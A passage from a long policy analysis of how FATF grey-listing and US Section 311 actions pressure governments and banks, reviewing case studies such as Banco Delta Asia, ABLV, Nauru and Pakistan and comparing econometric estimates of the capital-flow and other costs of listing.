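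Those expectations matter because regulators judge a bank partly by comparing it with other banks. Suppose three New York banks serve Laos and two of them leave. The payments they turned away, including any criminal ones, may now go to the third. If a scandal follows, its regulator will ask why it stayed when the others saw the danger. Each bank therefore has a reason to leave if it expects the others to. A public list gives them all the same warning on the same day, so they do not need to consult one another.

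The pressure then reaches the government through its own banks, as Alex Zerden, a former US Treasury official, describes in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), a review of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Local bankers are usually the first to feel the extra costs and delays, and they press the finance ministry and central bank for new laws. In Morse's case studies of Thailand and the Philippines, they helped to win legislation. A listed government also has nobody to bargain with. It cannot ask the FATF to stop banks from acting on the list, because the FATF never told them to.

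A serious objection is that large banks have little need for the FATF's help in identifying risky countries. They subscribe to commercial databases that cover millions of people and companies, and they screen customers against sanctions lists, corruption rankings and lists from several governments. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for correspondent banks. In one version, nine of the 107 questions mentioned the FATF, but none were about its lists. If banks already know about a country's problems, a listing may change little. Researchers disagree about whether money flows fall after a country is listed.

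Even so, market enforcement could work without much withdrawal. A finance minister who finds it credible that banks will leave has a reason to change the law before any of them does, even if they would in fact have stayed.

The theory also depends on laws that already make banks liable. A New York bank worries about Laos because American regulators can fine it for laundering. Banks would risk much less by ignoring a new list of countries that shelter the abuse of uploads, unless governments first made them liable for payments connected with that abuse.

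### Why banks do more than the FATF asks

The FATF asks governments only to take a grey-listing into account. In June 2026 it said that its standards do not envisage "cutting-off entire classes of customers". According to U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, the FATF has softened the language of its statements since 2016 to avoid unnecessarily harsh market reactions.

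The phrase "take into account" lets a bank decide how much weight to give the listing, and the penalties encourage it to give too much. A bank may face a fine and a scandal if it accepts a customer who turns out to be a launderer, but it usually loses only the fees if it turns away an honest one. National Law Review notes that FinCEN cautions banks against indiscriminate de-risking, but that caution is a much milder pressure than the risk of a $1.9 billion fine.

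A listing also makes it harder for a bank to defend itself if it misses laundering. The bank can say that the risk was hard to see in an unlisted country, but once the country is listed, investigators can point to a public document that described the gaps. Keeping extra invoices and a record of the questions it asked may not catch any criminals, but the bank can use them to show that it took the warning seriously.

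Some governments also go further than the FATF. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's, and EU law requires banks to apply enhanced checks to dealings with those countries. The FATF's advice can become a legal duty for a European bank some months later. Part of the apparently voluntary market reaction is therefore compliance with domestic law, which makes Morse's distinction between a signal and an order less sharp in Europe than in theory.

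### Section 311

The United States has a stronger tool in Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury name a foreign bank or a whole country as a "primary money laundering concern" and impose "special measures". Four of these require American banks to keep records or collect information. The fifth can forbid them to hold correspondent accounts for the named bank, which cuts it off from ordinary dollar payments. National Law Review's *FinCEN Imposes Section 311 Fifth Special Measure on Latvian Bank ABLV* (2018) explains that the measure also covers foreign banks that would give the named bank an indirect route to the United States.

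FinCEN normally publishes a finding against the bank and proposes the ban at the same time, then invites comments. The ban binds nobody until FinCEN issues a final rule. But banks in the United States and elsewhere often close the named bank's accounts as soon as they see the finding, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018). FinCEN describes a finding as a notice to the global financial community.

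#### Banco Delta Asia, 2005

Banco Delta Asia was a small bank in Macau, a Chinese territory. On 15 September 2005 the U.S. Treasury named it under Section 311 and called it a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government. FinCEN alleged that the bank had served North Korean state agencies for over 20 years.

The next day Hong Kong's banking regulator wrote to every bank it supervised, advising them to consider what to do about any relationship with Banco Delta Asia (HKMA, *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act*, 2005). American law did not require the letter. In Macau, depositors withdrew roughly a third of the bank's deposits within days. The government put its own administrators in charge and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. According to a later petition by the law firm Jones Day on the bank's behalf, its former managers were replaced in October 2005. In 2006 Macau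 passed a new law against money laundering and set up an office to analyse reports of suspicious transactions.

The final rule came only in March 2007, 18 months after the finding, and gave American banks 30 days before the ban took effect, according to the U.S. Treasury. By then the US government wanted the frozen money returned, because North Korea had made this a condition for progress in nuclear talks. But it had frightened commercial banks so thoroughly that they still refused to handle the money. The transfer eventually went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank in June 2007.

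Banco Delta Asia survived, but without its American accounts. FinCEN did not withdraw its finding about the bank until 2020, and in *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)* it said it would reassess whether the bank was still a concern.

#### ABLV, 2018

ABLV was Latvia's third-biggest bank, with assets of about €3.6 billion (National Law Review, *FinCEN proposes ban on Latvian bank*). On 13 February 2018 FinCEN announced a finding against it and proposed to bar it from American correspondent accounts. FinCEN alleged that ABLV had "institutionalized money laundering as a pillar" of its business (quoted in Orrick, *FinCEN proposes measure against Latvian bank for alleged money laundering schemes*, 2018).

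Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and ABLV could no longer raise enough cash. The European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail on 23 February, ten days after the announcement. ABLV's shareholders then voted to wind it up. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) set a comment deadline of 17 April, more than seven weeks after the bank collapsed. FinCEN later withdrew both the finding and the proposal, which had never become a binding ban.

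That spring, Latvia's parliament barred banks from serving certain kinds of shell company, which had been a large part of the business of banks like ABLV. Latvia made wider reforms over the next two years and avoided the grey list in 2020. It had been under pressure both from Section 311 and from a poor evaluation by its regional body in 2018, which had put it at risk of listing.

Both banks were in crisis before there was any final rule, which supports Morse's view that a credible public warning can lead people to move money before any order is issued. But these warnings named individual banks and came from a government that could cut off access to the dollar. Grey-listing is slower and much vaguer, so it would be a mistake to expect similar results from it.

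Section 311 also makes the United States answerable for the consequences, as the dispute over the North Korean money showed. Zerden reports Morse's argument that the FATF spares Washington some of the political damage of acting alone. A government named under Section 311 can blame the US Treasury, while a grey-listed government has to dispute an evaluation that officials from several countries wrote and the whole plenary approved.

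## What listing costs a country, and who pays

The costs of grey-listing consist mostly of money that never arrives, as when a foreign bank does not renew a loan or an investor builds a factory somewhere else. These losses are harder to see than the sudden collapse of a bank like ABLV, which the American finding destroyed in ten days and which grey-listing seldom causes. Economists have been trying to measure them for nearly two decades. Their estimates range from no effect to a fall in capital inflows equal to 7.6% of GDP.

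### The most recent estimates

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found that capital and banking inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of a FATF listing. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed at least once. They also used separate records of payments between banks, covering 204 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2017.

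Capital inflows are the money foreigners put into a country when they buy its shares and bonds, lend to its companies or build there. In an economy that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, a fall of that size would reduce inflows by $130 million to $260 million in each quarter near the listing. The country would be poorer by less than that, because it would have had to repay the loans. But a manufacturer that cannot borrow abroad may have to put off buying new machines.

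The effect of listing is hard to isolate because other things change at the same time. If American interest rates rise in the quarter when the FATF lists a country, investors may leave for better returns in New York, as they would have done without the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui used two methods to try to account for this.

One method compares a country's inflows in the quarters around its listing with the inflows expected for that country at that time. The expected figure accounts for the country's usual inflows, conditions that affected every country in the same quarter, and control variables such as its credit rating and exchange rate. Because there are dozens of possible controls, researchers could pick the ones that give a striking result. To avoid this, the researchers who used this method selected the controls with an algorithm called a lasso. It kept the variables that best predicted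 inflows and those that best predicted listing, and the final calculation used both sets.

With a full set of controls, capital inflows were about 2.6% of quarterly GDP lower than expected, and bank inflows about 2.1% lower. Replacing the lasso with random forests, which can pick up more complicated relationships, gave falls of 2.3% and 1.8%. The simplest calculation, which adjusted only for the country and the quarter, showed a fall that could easily have been due to chance. The result therefore depends on the controls. That is reasonable, since controls are meant to remove other influences, but a sceptic could question it.

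The other method tests for a sudden break in inflows when the FATF publishes its list. It fits one straight line to inflows in the year before a listing and another to inflows from the listing onwards, and measures the gap between them. A slow economic decline would tilt the lines without opening a gap. For example, if the first line points to inflows of 4.9% of GDP in the listing quarter and the second starts at 3.5%, the drop is 1.4 percentage points. The estimated drop was 1.25 percentage points of quarterly GDP for bank inflows and 1.43 for capital inflows.

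To check whether the FATF's publication schedule explained the drop, they randomly moved the listings to other FATF publication dates and repeated the calculation 500 times. The drops on these false dates were close to zero.

This method still rests on less data than the number of countries suggests. More than 20 of the listings in their table date from February 2010, so anything else that hit emerging economies early that year could look like an effect of listing. When they left out countries that the FATF had listed more than once, only 13 listings remained for bank inflows and 25 for capital inflows, though the drops shrank only slightly. Quarterly data also make a sudden break harder to detect. When a plenary lists a country in June, most of that quarter's money has already moved.

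### After a country leaves the list

When countries were removed from the list, inflows regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost at listing. Capital inflows, for instance, rose by 0.86 percentage points of quarterly GDP after falling by 1.43. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the shortfall to the cost of rebuilding correspondent relationships. A bank that has closed an account would have to repeat all its checks to reopen it, and may decide the business is not worth the trouble.

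The rest of the money may not be lost for good, because the rebound was measured at the moment of removal, and investors can often see a removal coming. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, had four months' public notice of its likely removal. Some money may return during such a wait, which would make the rebound at removal look small.

The size of the rebound is also very uncertain. The paper's tables give the standard error (a measure of likely error) for the 0.76-point recovery in bank inflows as 0.45 in some places and 0.65 in another. With either figure, the true recovery could plausibly be zero.

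The paper also converts its quarterly results into an annual cost of roughly 0.65% to 1.1% of GDP. This is an average over all the years in the data, including those in which the countries were not on the list. A finance minister could easily mistake it for the cost of a year on the list, which would be higher if the quarterly effect lasted all year.

### Larger estimates from earlier work

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. They also used a lasso, and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, about three times the newer figure. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts.

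The gap may come partly from how the two pairs of researchers adjusted for global economic conditions. Lagarda and Verastegui adjusted for anything that affected all countries in a given quarter. Kida and Paetzold used specific global variables, such as American interest rates and a measure of market fear. If investors were pulling out of emerging markets for a reason those variables missed, Kida and Paetzold's estimate of the effect of listing would include some of that withdrawal.

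Payment records provide similar evidence. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted monthly cross-border payments on SWIFT, the main messaging network between banks, from 2004 to 2014. According to Kida and Paetzold, they found that the rest of the world sent 7% to 10% fewer payments to a country after it was put on the grey list, while the number of payments leaving the country did not change consistently.

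These figures are for the number of payments, which can fall without much change in their total value. If a hundred migrants each stop sending $200, there are a hundred fewer payments, but the total value falls by only $20,000, which is less than many companies pay on a single invoice. The finding is therefore a better guide to how many people and firms have trouble with payments than to how much money a country loses.

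### The dispute over Morse's figures

Morse's theory of market enforcement predicts that banks will pull back from listed countries. She tested it with data from 2010 to 2015 on what banks in those countries owe to foreigners, and estimated that listing reduced these debts by about 15%.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran her calculation in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* and found that it covered only 10 of the 47 countries listed in that period. The other 37 dropped out because they lacked figures for at least one control variable, such as government debt. Some of the 10 were missing so many quarters that they had none from before or after the listing to compare with the listed quarters.

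Case-Ruchala and Nance could include the missing countries only by dropping the control variables. They first did this for Morse's 10 countries alone, and the estimate barely changed. When they then ran the same calculation on all 47 countries, the estimated fall shrank to about 3%, which could have been due to chance.

This is strong evidence against a general fall of 15%, but weaker evidence that listing has no effect, because the margin of error around the 3% fall runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of just under 1%. The calculation also has no controls, and Lagarda and Verastegui found no clear effect without controls either.

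Case-Ruchala and Nance also looked at foreign holdings of a country's shares and bonds, reasoning that investors can sell these faster than banks can reduce their loans. They again found no significant change. For the full set of countries, however, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a sixth, so the result doesn't rule out a serious loss.

Earlier researchers had also found little effect. Kudrle (2009) examined bank flows through 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007, mostly the years of the first blacklist, and found no systematic effect. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) used annual bank data for 126 countries, 29 of them listed. Kida and Paetzold report that this team found no consistent effect on total bank flows or inflows, but found that outflows increased while a country was listed.

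| Study | Countries and years | What they measured | Change with listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Cross-border bank money | No systematic change |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | Yearly growth in bank flows | No clear change in inflows; outflows up |
| Collin and colleagues | Countries on SWIFT, 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | Down 7–10% |
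| Morse | 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Banks' debts to foreigners | Down about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Banks' debts to foreigners | No significant change |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 2000–2024 | Capital inflows | Down 2.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

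### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between quarterly and annual data. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows dropped sharply at listing and then began to recover. If a country lost $300 million of investment in the spring and regained $250 million by the autumn, quarterly data would show both changes. Annual data, like those Balakina and her colleagues used, would show only a $50 million loss, which is hard to tell from an ordinary bad year.

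Another part comes from the difference between a debt and the borrowing that adds to it. The banks of a $40 billion economy, for example, might owe foreigners $10 billion and normally borrow $200 million more each quarter. If a listing cuts that to $100 million, new borrowing falls by 1% of quarterly GDP, not far from the drop that Lagarda and Verastegui found. But after a year the banks owe $10.4 billion instead of $10.8 billion, a difference of less than 4%.

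A study of new borrowing would show that it had halved, but the change might not stand out in total debt, which Morse and her critics measured. A fall of 4% is also within Case-Ruchala and Nance's margin of error, so their result and the newer one may reflect the same event.

Investors may also act before the listing. A country's evaluation normally becomes public about a year earlier, and money withdrawn at that point is not counted in the drop after listing. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated a drop in bank inflows of 1.25 points when they measured from the formal listing, and 1.55 points when they measured from the first public announcement. Kida and Paetzold found money leaving a few quarters before listing, and suggest that people inside a country know more about its problems than foreigners do.

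Comparing a country before and after its listing date will therefore understate the cost of the whole process. But investors who leave early may be reacting to the evaluation, and some would have left even if the FATF published no list. No study here fully separates the effect of a bad report from the effect of the list that follows it. Anyone who copies the system might therefore achieve part of the result by publishing critical reports without a list.

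The choice of countries also affects the estimates. Kudrle's sample consists entirely of tax havens, and some of their customers presumably came for the secrecy the FATF objected to. A listing might not deter those customers much. An emerging economy that depends on foreign banks for ordinary loans has more to lose. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) as further evidence that the estimates depend on which countries and which kinds of listing a researcher counts.

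Listing an emerging economy is more likely to cause a modest fall in new foreign money than to cut bank funding by 15% or have no effect. Most of the evidence is consistent with a fall of one or two per cent of quarterly GDP. That is enough to worry a finance minister, but many governments live through larger swings when commodity prices or American interest rates change.

### Which countries lose most

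The averages combine rich and poor countries, which fared differently. In emerging and developing economies, Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP and bank inflows by 2.1%. In advanced economies the falls were 1.2% and 0.9%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Losses were also larger in countries that trade heavily or put few restrictions on foreign capital.

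The likely reason is that a rich country has more alternatives when a foreign bank withdraws. Other banks may compete for the business, and the country's own banks may have branches in New York or London. A wealthy country that sheltered the abuse of uploads might therefore lose less from being listed than a poor one would.

Within a country, most of the losses fall on people other than the officials who left the gaps in the law. An importer waits longer for a payment to clear, for example, and a small company pays more for a loan. Some of the lost money was presumably criminal, and the FATF wants that loss, but the data cannot show how much. The paper argues that lawful businesses must bear a good part of the cost, because the channels it studied carry ordinary trade and investment. That inference is sensible, but the paper did not measure the share.

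### Aid

Aid donors and multilateral lenders may hold back too, not just private investors. Lagarda and Verastegui cite De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023), who found that grey-listing was associated with lower official development aid and multilateral lending.

An association of this kind could arise even if the listing itself didn't influence donors. Weak courts and corrupt ministers might lead the FATF to list a country and also make donors hesitate to send it money.

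If the listing does cause part of the fall, it makes the FATF's demands harder to meet. The FATF wants the government to hire investigators, train judges and build a register of company owners, all of which cost money. A poor government that loses aid has to find that money somewhere else, perhaps from the budget for schools or clinics.

### Remittances and charities

Many families pay for food and school fees with remittances, the money that migrants send home. None of the studies above estimates the effect of listing on remittances separately. Statisticians record remittances as transfers of income, not capital, so they could fall steeply without changing the capital inflows that Lagarda and Verastegui or Kida and Paetzold measured. The payment counts by Collin and his colleagues probably come closest to measuring remittances, but they do not separate family transfers from business payments.

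There are good reasons to expect listing to affect remittances. Many migrants use money-transfer companies, which need bank accounts to move funds between countries. Lagarda and Verastegui cite reports from the Financial Stability Board and a committee of central banks, which have tracked the decline of correspondent banking since 2015 and warned of its consequences for remittances. If a transfer company loses its bank, it may have to use a more expensive route. A cleaner in Madrid who sends $200 a month to Bolivia loses $48 a year if the fee rises from $10 to $14. A small change in the national accounts would understate that loss to a family living on the money.

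Charities face a similar problem, made worse by where they work. Suppose a medical charity needs to pay nurses and buy fuel in Yemen, which is on the grey list. The bank earns very little from the charity's account, and screening software can flag regular transfers to a country at war as possible terrorist financing. The bank may close the account or hold a payment for six weeks while it asks for receipts, and the clinic runs out of fuel.

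The grey list's share of this delay would be hard to measure, since war and sanctions already make banks nervous about Yemen. Charities' payments are also such a small part of a country's total inflows that even a severe effect on them would not show up in the estimates above.

People whose payments fail may turn to cash couriers, informal money dealers or stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Lagarda and Verastegui's data leave out most of this activity, so part of the loss they measured may be money that moved by another route. Kida and Paetzold looked for such a shift in the statistical entry for untraced cross-border flows. It rose slightly when a country joined the list, but by much less than recorded inflows fell, so they concluded that most of the decline was genuine. The police will find it harder to follow the money that did shift, which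 is the opposite of the FATF's aim.

### The complaint from poor countries

Critics of the lists say that rich countries wrote most of the standards and poor countries bear the costs of failing to meet them. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2025) argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies. Nigeria, Panama and the Philippines have each been on an FATF list three times since 2000, and each listing exposed their banks and traders to the costs again.

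Meeting the standards also takes a larger share of a poor state's resources than of a rich one's. Both need a unit to analyse suspicious transactions, supervisors for banks and estate agents, and prosecutors who understand company accounts. A rich government can pay for these with a small fraction of its budget. A government with a dozen trained financial investigators may have to take them off a corruption case at home to work on what its assessors have asked for.

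Exempting poor countries would create other victims, however. Weak controls make it easier for officials to move stolen public money abroad, and their own citizens lose it. A known exemption would also attract launderers from elsewhere. The more practical question is how far the FATF can adjust its demands to a country's means without creating the kind of gap it exists to close.

In October 2026, the FATF finished a project on the difficulties lower-capacity countries face. According to The Tribune, the plenary agreed to give these countries more support through a "proportionate, risk-based approach" without changing the standards. It also agreed to introduce tailored assessments. Under these, a country that loses millions to customs fraud but has few casinos could, for example, deal with its customs service first.

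Making allowances for a country's poverty in assessments may help some governments avoid the grey list, particularly alongside the 2024 rules that already keep many small economies out of active review. It helps much less if the FATF lists the country anyway, because a compliance officer in New York will still see the country on the list, and the account will cost just as much to check.

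## When listed governments reform

Most listed governments eventually do what the FATF asks. By June 2023 it had publicly identified 98 countries, and 72 of them had made the required reforms, according to U4. *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002) reports that most of the nearly twenty jurisdictions on the first blacklist passed new laws within two years. These figures show how many governments satisfied the FATF or changed their laws. Finding out whether criminals laundered less money as a result is much harder.

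### How outside pressure becomes law

Senior politicians in a newly listed country may never have heard of the FATF. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that the national banking association is often the one that warns them.

Banks don't usually ask for more regulation, but a listing can make it the cheaper option. If a new law would cost a bank $2 million a year in staff and software, but losing its account in New York would cost it $5 million, the bank has a reason to lobby for the law. So does an exporter who waits an extra week for every payment, even if he has never thought about money laundering.

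When they lobby the finance ministry and the central bank, both probably gain influence within the government. A justice ministry might have set aside a bill on confiscating criminal assets for years because its prosecutors had other priorities. Once the country is listed, the finance minister can tell the cabinet that every importer is paying for the delay and name the date of the next FATF plenary.

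The action plan then lists the changes the government must make. U4 cites an analysis which found that the plans for sub-Saharan African countries contained much the same requirements: a national risk assessment, closer supervision of banks and other businesses, accurate registers of company owners, better-equipped investigators, and a working system for freezing terrorists' assets. Nigeria's 2023 plan, for example, required the authorities to be able to find out quickly who owns a company, and to penalise companies that break the disclosure rules. Officials can turn each item into a legal clause or a budget line and report it as finished.

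In the Philippines, many families depend on money from relatives abroad, and Morse found that remittance companies were important advocates of reform. Foreign bank lending to the country changed little when the FATF put it on the grey list, but fell sharply once the FATF threatened a more serious listing. In June 2012, the month of a FATF plenary, the Philippines enacted a law that made terrorist financing a separate crime.

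Türkiye moved so slowly that the FATF needed a different threat, which was to suspend its membership. Its parliament passed a law on terrorist financing in February 2013, about two weeks before the deadline.

### Morse's test

Morse tested whether listed countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones. In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime, and in 2009 about 20 had a law she counted as strong. About six years later, more than 100 did. The current lists began in 2010, just before most of this increase.

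She told the UCLA Burkle Center that after 60 months almost all the listed countries had adopted such a law, compared with about 25% of the unlisted ones. The listed countries had also started further behind, since none of them had a strong law in 2009, while about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed did.

Morse also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. Although 100% is only four times 25%, the figures roughly agree if "eight times" refers to the chance of adopting a law in any given month. If a quarter of unlisted countries adopt a law within five years, countries adopting at eight times that rate would reach about 90%.

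The FATF does not choose countries at random, so the two groups differ in other ways. Some unlisted countries were too small for the FATF to pursue and faced little pressure. Listed countries also needed a strong law to get off the list. The test is therefore good evidence that governments do what is required for removal, but it provides little evidence about reforms that the FATF did not demand.

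Still, the effect is large, and two details support Morse's theory of market enforcement. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, adopted comprehensive laws more slowly than some listed countries with far fewer resources. Countries also complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as the theory predicts.

### Liechtenstein, 2000 to 2001

The FATF put Liechtenstein on its first blacklist in June 2000. It objected to a weak system for reporting suspicious transactions, poor legal cooperation with foreign investigators, and too few staff working on money laundering. Trustees and lawyers could also open bank accounts there without naming the client who owned the money.

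That year Liechtenstein passed a law on legal assistance to other countries and revised its criminal law and its rules on checking customers. It ended the anonymous accounts and expanded its courts, financial police and supervisors. The FATF removed it from the list in June 2001, a year after listing it.

But the scandal had begun before the listing. In November 1999 *Der Spiegel* published allegations by Germany's foreign intelligence service that banks, judges and politicians in Liechtenstein were helping organised criminals launder money. The government asked a prosecutor, Kurt Spitzer, to investigate. He concluded that financial crime was no more common there than in the rest of Europe, but found organisational failings, particularly in legal assistance. The government might have fixed some of these failings without the FATF, though perhaps not within a year.

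Liechtenstein was also rich enough to hire the people it needed, and most of its financial business survived the reforms. The number of companies based there fell from 84,000 in 2000 to 80,000 in 2002. Its tax secrecy also survived until a separate scandal in 2008 forced further changes.

### Nauru, 2000 to 2005

The FATF listed Nauru at the same time as Liechtenstein. Nauru had no law against money laundering, and its offshore banks existed only on paper. The FATF wanted it to make laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and deal with the offshore banks.

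Nauru passed an anti-money-laundering law in August 2001, but the FATF found it inadequate and called for countermeasures that December. Nauru amended the law almost immediately. The shell banks kept their licences, though, so the countermeasures stayed in place.

In December 2002 the US Treasury named Nauru under Section 311, which threatened to cut it off from American banks. Within months, Nauru passed legislation to abolish its offshore banks. The FATF lifted its countermeasures in October 2004 and removed Nauru from the list a year later, more than five years after adding it.

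Nauru had been under the FATF's countermeasures for a year without closing the banks, so the American threat seems to have been the more immediate cause of the closures. The government also depended heavily on Australian aid and was nearly bankrupt because the phosphate that had once made the island rich was running out. It could not easily defy the United States and Australia to keep collecting bank licence fees.

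The reform removed a channel for laundering. Nauru could close the banks without convicting anyone, because they existed only as licences. The launderers could still take their money to another country, and no one knows how many did.

Ordinary Nauruans later had trouble finding a bank. Morse told the UCLA Burkle Center that Nauru was one of the few countries that had been completely cut off, with no bank willing to operate there. The listing may have contributed, but the government's bank had also become insolvent, and the island was too small to be a very profitable market.

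### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

Pakistan joined the grey list in June 2018, three years after leaving it. Its action plan had 27 items, mostly about terrorist financing. The FATF wanted Pakistan to investigate and prosecute people who raised money for terrorist groups, seize those groups' property, and stop couriers from carrying their cash across the border.

Pakistan was supposed to finish the plan by September 2019, but that October the FATF found that it had largely dealt with only five of the items. In 2020 parliament passed more than a dozen related laws, and by June 2021 only one item remained. The FATF then added a second plan with seven items on money laundering, because a 2019 evaluation by Pakistan's regional body had found further problems. Pakistan completed both plans in 2022 and left the list that October, after four years and four months.

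Pakistan's action plan required action against people whom earlier governments had treated leniently. One was Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, whom India and the United States accuse of organising the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. He had been repeatedly detained and released over the years. In February 2020, a few days before a FATF plenary, a Pakistani court convicted him of offences connected with terrorist financing and sentenced him to prison. The timing suggests that FATF's listing of Pakistan influenced the case.

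Pakistan was under other pressure at the same time. The United States had suspended most of its security aid in January 2018, then joined Britain, France and Germany in pushing for the listing. In 2019 Pakistan needed a $6 billion loan from the IMF, and the loan programme committed it to improving its controls on terrorist financing. The grey list probably worked better because Pakistan was short of foreign currency and its lender wanted the same reforms.

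### New laws, prosecutions and crime

Nershi (2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime, yet many banks still fail to carry out the checks required by law. In field experiments that Nershi cites, banks in wealthy countries were among the worst at screening customers for laundering risk. The Panama Papers, documents leaked in 2016, showed that banks and law firms routinely broke the rules in their dealings with corrupt officials and organised criminals.

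Uganda seems to have gone through one of the cycles of superficial compliance that Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro warn about. According to U4, the country made a high-level commitment to an action plan in February 2014, passed several laws and regulations between 2015 and 2017, and left the grey list in November 2017. It was back on the list in February 2020, after an evaluation rated it non-compliant with 21 of the 40 Recommendations. An action plan covers only the gaps the FATF considers most serious, so a country can complete its plan and still fail many of the other standards.

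When a listed government passes a law but fails to enforce it, the reason may be poverty as much as bad faith, since enforcing a law is much harder than passing one without money or expertise. Senegal, listed in 2021, lacked the funds and technical expertise to train staff in its financial businesses, and most people there paid in cash, which leaves investigators few records.

Defenders of the FATF usually answer the charge of superficial compliance by saying that it now grades countries on effectiveness as well as on their laws. South Africa passed a wide-ranging law on financial crime in December 2022, but the FATF still put the country on the grey list two months later. Zerden sees the effectiveness grades as a hopeful intermediate step, since Morse's book does not test whether the system reduces money laundering or terrorist financing.

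The grades make empty legislation less useful, but they mostly measure what the authorities do. If a country's convictions for laundering rise from 10 to 40 a year, its police may have improved, or there may be more laundering to find. If criminals start to avoid the country because its police are good, it may have fewer cases to show the assessors. Morse said in her UCLA Burkle Center talk that people do not agree on what an effective law looks like, and that the FATF was putting more emphasis on the criminal assets that countries freeze and recover. The amount recovered is useful to know, but a country that recovers $50 million could be stopping half its laundering or a thousandth of it.

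No one has good figures for how much money is laundered, so it is very hard to test whether listing reduces laundering. The abuse of uploads could be just as hard to count if it happened on private machines. Terrorism is easier to study because most attacks become public.

### Does terrorism fall?

The case for controls on terrorist financing is strongest for expensive attacks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and most of the hijackers' money went through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. If banks block such payments, terrorists may have to carry out fewer or cheaper attacks. The controls can do much less to prevent cheap attacks, such as a stabbing by a man who bought the knife with his wages.

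Jessica Davis, president of the consulting firm Insight Threat Intelligence (Rubinstein, *Follow the Money*), has tested both the laws and the lists. In *Understanding the Effects and Impacts of Counter-Terrorist Financing Policy and Practice* (2024), she found little evidence of what two decades of these policies had achieved. The results of her own tests seem to contradict each other.

Davis (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity*, used data from 1980 to 2018 to compare terrorism in 190 countries before and after each signed the UN convention against terrorist financing. She used the year of signing because she had no list of the dates when countries passed their laws. One of her datasets covers domestic and cross-border attacks, and the other covers only cross-border attacks.

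| After signing the convention | All attacks | Cross-border attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 14% lower | 64% lower |
| People killed | 25% lower | 49% lower |
| People killed or injured | 19% lower | 42% lower |

Davis says that these results do not show that the laws caused the decline. The date a country signed the convention is also a poor substitute for the date it had a working law. More than 130 countries signed in 2000 and 2001, but Morse found that only about 20 had strong laws in 2009. Because so many signed at about the same time, Davis was mostly comparing the years before about 2001 with the years after. Airport security, intelligence sharing and much else changed at the same time, and her published models do not adjust for the year. Cross-border attacks were also declining over much of this period, which may explain much of the 64%.

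Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) describes how Davis tested the lists using Morse's records of FATF listings, updated to 2018. She looked at terrorism three years after a listing, to give reforms time to work, and found that it was still increasing. The result was statistically significant in seven of her eight models, but the article does not give the size of the increase. Davis calls the findings preliminary and does not conclude that the FATF should abandon its lists.

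This is not evidence that listing causes terrorism, because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and some of them are close to war. Syria and Yemen, for example, were both on the February 2010 list. Three years later, Syria was in a civil war and Yemen was fighting insurgents. The article says the models controlled for how autocratic and well regulated a country was, and how many attacks it had already suffered, but it does not mention civil war.

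Another difficulty is that one country's reforms may mainly reduce attacks in another. Militant attacks in Pakistan increased around the time it left the grey list, largely because the Pakistani Taliban grew stronger after the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021. But many of the FATF's demands concerned groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which mainly attacks India. If Pakistan cut off money for an attack in Mumbai, the benefit would appear in India's figures, while Pakistan's could still get worse.

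Morse also found that terrorist attacks and deaths fell after countries adopted comprehensive laws, but she warned that this was only a correlation. A government worried enough to pass such a law is probably also hiring more police and watching more suspects.

A better test would compare countries that barely qualified for FATF review with countries that narrowly missed qualifying. Under the fourth round's rules, a country with failing grades on 20 Recommendations qualified and one with 19 might not, though the two could be otherwise very similar. If terrorism later fell more in the countries just over the threshold, the listing process would be a more likely cause. But there may be too few of these countries to give a clear answer, especially since most countries have few terrorist attacks in any year.

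## Where listing has failed

Most listed governments that have yet to satisfy the FATF are probably still working through their action plans. But a few have been listed for so long that another deadline is unlikely to change much. The FATF has also never put Russia on its current lists, despite years of requests from Ukraine.

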